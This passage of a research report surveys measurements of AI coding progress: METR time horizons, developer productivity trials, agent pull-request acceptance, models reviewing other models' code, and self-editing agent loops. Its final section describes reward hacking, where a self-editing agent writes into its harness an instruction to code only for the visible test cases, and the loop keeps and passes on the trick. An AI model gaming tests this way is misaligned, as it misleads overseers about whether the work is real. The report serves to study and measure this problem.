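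Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), estimates each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the pattern must hold for tasks longer than those in the suite, which stops at about 30 hours.

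### One year ahead

Suppose the November horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. After a year it would be

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 272 hours,

or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. It would pass 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues treat as a month of work, after about nine and a half months.

This calculation depends most on the growth rate. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon after a year would be about 89 hours. An error in the starting point matters less. If 27 hours is too high by a factor of 2.3, every later milestone would arrive a little over four months later than calculated.

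The calculation also assumes that the 272-hour tasks resemble today's, with clear instructions and an automatic score, and that tasks don't become unusually hard for AI as they get longer. Finally, the model would still fail half of the 272-hour tasks. If the 80% horizon stays four to six times shorter, it would be between 45 and 68 hours.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of coding agents, makes a similar projection but leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, which would exclude the starting point used here. It presents its dates as an extrapolation, not as a forecast of when agents will replace products.

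Cotra's own forecasts show how hard it is even to check such a projection. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks the estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of that, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours on the kind of tasks in METR's suite. The figure reported in November, 27 hours, is close to her first guess but was measured on harder tasks, so it doesn't show which guess was better.

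### Tests with other kinds of work

SWE-bench, the test made from real bug reports, has gone from very hard to saturated. When Jimenez and colleagues introduced it in 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the bugs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Near the top of the scale, a model's remaining failures may reflect faulty tasks as much as missing ability, and the score has little room to rise, even if the next model is much better.

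The benchmark also shows how much a trend depends on how human task times are measured. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, half the doubling time they found on their own tasks for the same period. They suspect that the difference comes from the human task times. SWE-bench's annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer already familiar with the code, and for the easiest bugs these estimates were much shorter than the times METR's contractors took. The shorter estimates made early models look weaker and later progress look faster.

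The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, many of them outside software, at least as well as a professional, as judged by people. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is good evidence that progress extends beyond work a program can score, though the best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

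Models have done less well on work inside organizations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard expected of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original suite.

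Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap. He converts models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks into METR-style hours, which gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. The central estimates for real work by the companies' own staff are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark-based figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

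His conversion probably exaggerates the gap. METR's November result was 27 hours at 50% success, which suggests an 80% horizon of perhaps five or six hours. That is still 25 to 30 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap could come from requests that were impossible to fulfil as written. If more than a fifth of the short tasks were impossible, no model could complete 80% of them.

The two sides disagree most about how fast time horizons are growing. If horizons on real work were 30 times shorter than METR's but doubled just as fast, they would lag METR's trend by about a year and a half. Naam argues from OpenAI's data for June to October that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, METR's trend would be a poor guide to when agents can take over most of a developer's job.

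### What the tasks leave out

Every task in METR's suite has a goal that a program can check, unlike a request for clearer month-end reports. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs that agents were not improving on less tidy work. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence against Naam's view, though even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

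METR also times people who are new to the code. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A 27-hour task might therefore take an experienced maintainer only a few hours. The difference is probably smaller on long tasks, since a newcomer learns the code along the way.

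A test task ends before anyone has to maintain the result. METR reported in one of its *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Test tasks also involve no colleagues. A developer who changes the tax tables in an accounting program may need to ask an accountant what a rule means, persuade another team to accept the change, and adapt when that team alters the same code.

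METR's standard runs also leave out teamwork among agents, so the horizon can understate what agents can do. Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6, a model with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, wrote a C compiler that Cotra thinks would take people weeks or months. Her explanation is that several people can't usefully share a one-hour bug fix, but most months-long projects consist of smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and keep making progress on projects of almost any size.

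Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large human team would need. By that measure, the Bun port would probably be much shorter than the year Sumner estimated for three engineers, because a larger team could have divided up the files. A bug that one person has to spend a week tracking down would still count as a week.

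## Studies of developers and of the code agents write

METR's task tests measure what an agent can do alone once somebody has written out the task. Most coding agents work for developers, who have to choose the task, explain it, wait for the result, read it and often correct it. An agent can pass hard tests and still save its user little time, so researchers have also measured how much work people finish with AI and what happens to the code afterwards.

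### The trial that found a slowdown

*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) recounts three early field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI code suggestions raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Counting tasks can mislead because a developer with AI may split one job into several. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a METR trial that avoided this problem by having developers list their tasks in advance and comparing how long the tasks took.

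The trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. Each worked on a large open-source project, one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had contributed to it for five years on average. They listed real bugs and features, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The outcome was the relative change in time:

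S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. At 19%, a two-hour task would take about two hours and 23 minutes. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

| | Change in time with AI |
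|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

METR's staff labeled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help. Developers also said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative because the groups they compared were small.

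The result applies to a particular setting and is now old. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests. The paper says AI might already speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Even after many hours with the tools, the developers still thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. That mistake still matters for every later study that relies on asking people.

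### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its result. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the original developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

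Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has two tasks, one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, and another that takes two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 22 hours to four, but if the developer submits only the second task, the trial shows no effect. METR had also lowered pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) therefore considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup.

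An outside analysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives some support to this view. It finds a 6% speedup across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell which tasks will benefit, the tasks they held back would have raised the average speedup, though by an unknown amount. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the new data suggest "material acceleration", but the measured times don't support a conclusion that strong without the argument about missing tasks.

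### Newer trials compare models or follow the finished work

A study can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This design can't measure the gain over working without AI. The task also had a single number to improve, which suits agents better than most development work does.

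From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5, which allowed a test of coding models on ordinary work. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a hard coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

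That measure could not rise much, because developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request had also merged it in 95% of cases. Hua also looked at upgrades between other Claude models, where the number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). This is better evidence against a large immediate jump in output, though the number would not change if developers finished the same number of changes sooner.

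Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial outside software with a longer follow-up. Researchers recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave Claude Code to 400 of them, chosen at random. Six months later, these 400 had begun 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. The trial is a weak test of what AI can do, because six months may be too short to finish a paper and 35% of the control group used AI for data analysis anyway, compared with 42% of those given free access. But unlike many studies of developers, it measures starting work separately from finishing it.

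The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement between studies. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used five. A team can write more lines of code and open more pull requests without releasing more software.

### What people report about their own productivity

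Surveys are cheap and can cover many more people than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. METR asked them in three ways how much AI had raised the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The median answer for how much AI had increased their speed was 3 times, and Anthropic's research staff have reported even larger gains.

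The speedup from using an agent can differ a lot from the value it adds. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, and she would not have built it without AI. Her gain is the dashboard's value to her team minus the hour she spent, rather than nine hours saved. Agents make many such low-priority jobs quick to do, so people who think in terms of speed will tend to overstate how much more they accomplish.

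To answer even a clear question about value, people have to imagine how a month would have gone without AI. METR asked survey respondents how long the same value would have taken to produce without AI, or how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire. In METR's early-2025 trial, people overestimated by about 40 percentage points how much time AI had saved on tasks they had just done. METR's employees, who know that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have corrected for the error, or overcorrected.

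The respondents may not be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR read the seven most extreme responses, which claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could inspect public work for two of them and was confident that both respondents had overstated their gains.

Records of what people did with agents don't rely on memory, but they still don't show how much the work was worth. METR (2026) analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that using the agent cut the time their tasks took by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people give agents the tasks that agents are suited to.

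### What happens to agents' pull requests

Published acceptance rates for coding agents' pull requests to public GitHub projects vary widely. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 84% of 567 pull requests created with Claude Code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, of which maintainers rejected 46%. Projects usually accept a larger share of people's pull requests. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged at most 68% of agents' pull requests in any quarter of their development, compared with about 85% of people's.

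Much of this variation comes from differences between projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes that agents wrote to make software run faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some projects may use agents better, but others don't accept code from agents, regardless of its quality.

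Pull requests are rejected for many reasons besides bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates of other work, or failed builds and tests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 cases that outcomes reflect both an agent's ability and a project's way of working.

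A project may accept a change that no one has read carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. About 61% have no recorded review, and in most of the rest only agents left reviews. People took part in the recorded reviews of 5,350 pull requests, or 16%. Some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that people read is higher by an unknown amount.

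METR (2026) paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they weren't told who had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, which shows how much reviewers differ. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

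Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem, although every test had passed. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor normally could. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though the company says they don't all agree.

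Security flaws, duplicated code and later rework are harder to find in merge records because the damage comes after the merge. In the accounting program, an agent might write a new function to format dates without noticing that the program already has one. The tests pass, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees nothing wrong. A year later, somebody corrects one of the two functions, and invoices and exports start to show different dates. A security flaw can stay hidden just as long, until somebody exploits it. Code with a high acceptance rate may therefore have many such problems or none.

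### When agents write faster than people can read

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and that the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. Engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial.

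*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI at different times or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests, but did not complete significantly more tasks or projects. The data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. The tasks did not appear to have become longer, based on predictions from their descriptions. But reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

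A small example shows how this can cancel out faster coding. Suppose three people review changes to the accounting program. Each has five hours a day for it and needs half an hour to read a change properly, so together they can manage 30 readings a day. Developers submit 24 changes a day. The reviewers send back 10% of what they read, and each corrected change needs another reading. The number of readings they need is

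24 / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 27 a day,

which they can handle. The team then adopts agents. Submissions rise by a quarter to 30 a day, and reviewers have to send back 25% of what they read. Now they need

30 / (1 − 0.25) = 40 readings a day.

The backlog grows by ten readings a day. After 20 working days it stands at 200, and a new change waits almost seven working days for its first reading. The reviewers approve 75% of their 30 daily readings, or 22.5 changes a day, so the team finishes slightly less work than before even though it writes 25% more code.

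The team could hire a fourth reviewer. It could also get the agents to submit cleaner changes, although reducing returns to 10% again would still leave 33 readings a day. Reviewing each change in 22.5 minutes would stop the backlog from growing but not clear it. If the agents later produced 120 changes a day with the same share of returns, each reading would have to take less than six minutes to keep the backlog from growing. The company's statistics would then show no growing queue, but only because reviewers were checking changes less thoroughly.

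Hua's sample may include some of this. The typical pull request in it was merged less than half an hour after it was opened, and 90% had no approval from another account. Many were in the developers' own projects, where nobody else may have been available to review them and a mistake might harm few people. Merging code this quickly and without another person's approval would be riskier in a program that prepares other companies' taxes.

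Slow review also limits how quickly agents can help build better agents. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the others. A company whose engineers write code several times faster can't release new models several times faster if each change still waits for a person to review it.

### Models that review other models' code

Companies can reduce their reviewers' workload by giving part of it to models. At Anthropic, Claude checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website.

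All of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the figure doesn't support replacing human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught and Claude might have missed. It also excludes false alarms, which would create a new backlog if engineers had to investigate 20 of them for every real bug.

The test also had Claude review code that Anthropic attributes to its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the company's code. A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 30% do when they miss the same faults.

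Two copies of one model are probably somewhere in between. A fresh copy that hasn't seen the writing agent's reasoning can still catch a slip, as one of Bun's reviewing agents did when it found a memory fault in plausible-looking code. It is less likely to catch a mistake that comes from training, such as an error about how a tax rule applies at the end of the month. The writing agent builds the error into the accounting program and its tests. The reviewing agent makes the same error, so the code, the tests and the review all agree. If an accountant were asked to check the program, they might notice the error at once.

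Using a model from another company would remove some of these shared mistakes, but models trained on much of the same public text may still share others. People who review code also come to understand it, a benefit no reviewing model can replace. If they stop, they will be less able to judge later changes or to tell when the reviewing model is wrong. A team could estimate that risk by planting known faults in agent-written changes and comparing how many the model and the people find.

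## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code

In the studies of developers, people built every agent and decided how to improve the next version. Since 2025, several research groups have given agents some of that work by letting them edit their own harness, the software around the model. Their scores on coding benchmarks have risen a lot, but it is harder to establish whether the agents also got better at improving themselves, as recursion requires.

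### The common loop

Most of these systems keep an archive of agent versions and their scores, and repeat the same steps.

1. The loop picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. The parent reads records of earlier attempts at tasks and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change in a copy of that code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts a set of tasks.
5. An evaluator, usually a test suite, scores the results.
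6. The loop adds the child to the archive or discards it.
7. The next round begins, unless the budget has run out.

Suppose the parent agent finds that it often rewrote a whole file to correct one line, and sometimes damaged other lines in the process. It writes a tool that replaces only chosen lines. The child, which has this tool, fixes 22 of 50 bugs, compared with the parent's 19, so the loop keeps the child and later agents inherit the tool.

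An agent in such a loop can change its harness, which consists of its prompts, tools, memory and workflow (the order in which it plans, edits and tests). People usually hold constant the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the budget and the rule for choosing which versions of the agent to modify next. A few systems also train the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse, and training as slower but more lasting. Keeping the model fixed also makes the results easier to interpret, because a higher score must then come from the new harness or from luck.

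### The first self-editing coding agents

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open and overwrite files, run commands and call subagents. In each round, the best agent so far edited the code. They ranked the agents by

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)),

where p is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost per problem in dollars and t is the time in seconds. Running out of time halved the result. An agent could therefore move up by becoming cheaper or faster without solving more problems.

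The run had 15 rounds of editing and cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the share the agent solved rose from 17% to a high of 53%. The agent soon wrote better tools for editing parts of files. In round nine it added a tool that finds where a program defines a function or variable, and its score went from 27% to 47%, but the score was back at 27% in round 13. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so small differences between rounds may be due to chance. The highest of the 16 scores is probably partly luck, but the overall rise is too large for luck to explain.

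The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It keeps an archive of agents and selects parents from it to modify. An agent's chance of being selected rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. Zhang and colleagues kept this chance above zero for every agent because a mediocre one may contain a feature that becomes useful several generations later. Each parent studies its own benchmark records, describes the next feature it needs, and implements it. The resulting child enters the archive only if its code runs and it can still edit code.

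The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 rounds, the best agent had improved editing tools and handled long contexts better. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full system also outperformed a version without the archive, in which every edit built on the latest agent. This suggests that keeping weaker agents helped the search avoid dead ends.

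### Why the best scorer may be a poor parent

Both systems favor high-scoring agents as parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is short-sighted, because an agent that fixes many bugs may have children that fix few. The following example uses an invented family tree in which every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Own score | Scores of its two children | Whole family |
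|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 8 and 7 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| B | 8 of 20 | 11 and 11 | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Agent A might carry a long list of fixes for common Python errors, which helps with the benchmark but hinders it when it edits its own harness. Agent B might have a tool that summarizes failed runs. B fixes fewer bugs but chooses better changes for its children. A loop that always picks the highest scorer would edit A again. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of each agent and all its descendants. This ranks B above A, and B's children, at 55% each, above both. It then draws a parent at random, with odds that favor high pooled scores but leave some chance for agents with few results.

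Wang and colleagues measured how well different scores predict the success of an agent's later descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for the scores that earlier systems used, and 0.63 and 0.78 for the family score. Their system reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.33% for the better of the two earlier systems, and needed 2.38 times less processor time. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that this test had 60 tasks, so the lead is only two tasks.

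Once a parent is chosen, it must work out what to change. In the systems so far, it usually studies one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. A parent may compare its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another family. For example, an agent that fails to export a file might blame the export code. If it also fails on a tax calculation, and it stopped testing too early both times, the testing habit is a more likely cause. With these comparisons and a fixed open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the edits were not merely tailored to the first model.

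Gains this large are not typical. Darzi and colleagues ran Huxley-style selection twelve times in each of four settings, with two models and two benchmarks, and scored the final agents on tasks that weren't used to select them. The starting agent could already test its code and retry once. Selection raised its score by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points. The best of 96 trial edits, each made to the starting agent or one of its children, had already gained 1.6 to 3.2 points. A few good edits can therefore provide about half the gain from a much longer search.

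### Eight days against two years of expert work

Weco AI applied the loop to an agent that does AI research tasks instead of fixing bugs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², as two loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives a program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a small trained model, and keeps rewriting the program until it has spent a fixed sum. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's harness.

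The inner agent sees a public score while it works. The outer loop grades its final programs on hidden data:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r(x̂ₜ)

Here T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the program that agent a submitted for task t, and r is that program's hidden score. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it raises g. Every version has the same budget, so an agent can't score higher by using a larger one.

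In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The company then compared the agents on four outside benchmarks that had not influenced the run. The ranges are one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After eight days | Expert-tuned agent |
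|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The new agent clearly improved on the starting agent, but it clearly beat the expert-tuned agent only on ALE-Bench. The two were about level on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task. On ALE-Bench, two years of tuning had left the expert-tuned agent no better than the starting agent, a pared-down version of an older Weco product.

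The eight-day run also depended on the two years of human work that it appears to outdo, because the outer agent, which did the rewriting, was the expert-tuned agent itself. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the one the inner agents used.

An engineer would recognize many of the changes. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the new one used a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. The new agent also switched between five strategies instead of always refining its best program. It added a rule for avoiding programs that scored high by luck, but the rule never changed which program it submitted. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which parts of the final agent matter and which are leftovers.

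### Does a later agent improve itself faster?

Weco calls its loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But in the main run, the expert-tuned agent proposed every rewrite. The inner agent never rewrote its own harness, although some of its tasks involved improving one. The improver therefore stayed the same, and the run was an automated search for a better agent.

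A search like this produces a rising line of best scores even when nothing is getting better at searching. Suppose 100 agents receive scores at random from the same range. The chance that the *k*th score is the highest so far is 1/*k*, so the expected number of new records after the first agent is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two other runs. These counts are therefore poor evidence of a sustained trend. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence that the agent improved, because a lucky score would not repeat on new tasks.

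Even a score that rises faster and faster would not prove recursion. In a simple model that Liu and colleagues use for their Mendel system, a harness has L parts, d of them faulty, and each task needs k parts to work. The chance of solving a task is

((L − d)/L)ᵏ.

If an agent has 100 parts and each task needs four of them, repairing 10 of 20 faulty parts raises the expected score by 25 points, from 41% to 66%. Repairing the other 10 raises it by 34 points, to 100%. The second gain is larger even though the improver works no faster.

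A better way to test whether a later improver is better at improving agents than an earlier one is to give both the same starting agent and the same budget, as in the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's rising scores don't show whether its later versions were better improvers. The Huxley and Mendel systems beat earlier methods, but researchers designed the family score and the new comparisons, so those advantages show that people improved the loop.

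The Darwin Gödel Machine offers more direct evidence. In one control run, the original agent made every edit, even after its descendants had improved. The full system, in which improved agents edited themselves, did better. This suggests that agents that were better at fixing bugs were also better at changing their own code. It doesn't show that the advantage grew from one generation to the next. People also wrote the procedure that turned each agent's test results into instructions for what to change, and the agents could not edit that procedure.

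In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included the improvement procedure in the code that agents could rewrite. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had helped. To test whether these additions made the agents better at making improvements, the team took agents that had developed on two jobs, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, and had them build agents for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They did this well, and a further comparison showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure, not the code for the earlier jobs.

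That is good evidence of recursion over a limited stretch. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, however, the gains were only comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so an editable improvement procedure gave no clear advantage in programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a system that also trains its model. Copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, worked on research tasks as an orchestrator and subagents. The same model judged the results and rewrote the team's workflow, which sets out each subagent's role, what it must report and the order of the work. The researchers then trained the model on records of its best runs, with the workflow instructions removed, so that it would learn to follow the workflow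 without them.

A further test examined whether the model also wrote better workflows after one round of training. The original model carried out workflows written by both versions, so that only the workflows differed. Two stronger outside models judged the results and preferred those from the trained model's workflows in 64% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The trained model had therefore become a better improver, though eight of the 12 test tasks had also supplied its training data.

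Lee and colleagues also found weak evidence that the improvement accelerates. On three tasks kept out of training, the model after one round beat the original in 53.9% of judgments, and the model after two rounds beat the one-round model in 60.8%. The increase could easily be chance, since there were only two rounds and three tasks.

Weco ran the most direct test on a fixed budget, which it calls an ignition test. It let the best agent from the first half of its run drive the outer loop in one group of runs, and kept the expert-tuned agent in that role in the other. Each group had three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the expert-tuned one. The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the expert-tuned agent after about 40, which would be a large gain in speed if it held up.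 Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much, and they could not afford more.

These experiments provide evidence for some single steps of recursion, in which one improver does better than the one before. None shows a series of improvers in which each is reliably faster than the last. Showing this would require repeating whole runs many times, each with its own rounds of editing and testing.

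### Reward hacking by a self-editing agent

A coding agent that games a test usually spoils one result, but in a self-editing loop the agent can write the trick into its own harness. For example, an edit might instruct the agent to read the tests first and write code that handles only the cases in them. If the task is to write an export function, the function might then work for the three files in the test suite and fail on others. Because the edit raises the score, the loop keeps it, and every later version built from that agent inherits the instruction.

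*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls reward hacking a central failure mode of systems that improve code using feedback from running it. The problem may grow as tasks get longer and more complex. Srikanth and colleagues cite the earlier *SpecBench* (2026), where the gap between the score agents could see and their hidden results widened on such tasks.

Hidden grading removes some of these edits. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected scored higher than the current agent on the public measure but not on the hidden one. A loop that relied on the public score would have kept them.

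Weco also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that the loop had never used. The agents wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and tried to make them fast in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train AI models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel sped up by more than 2% in the isolated test but lost over half of that speedup, or crashed, in the training program. This definition includes unintentional overfitting as well as deliberate tricks.

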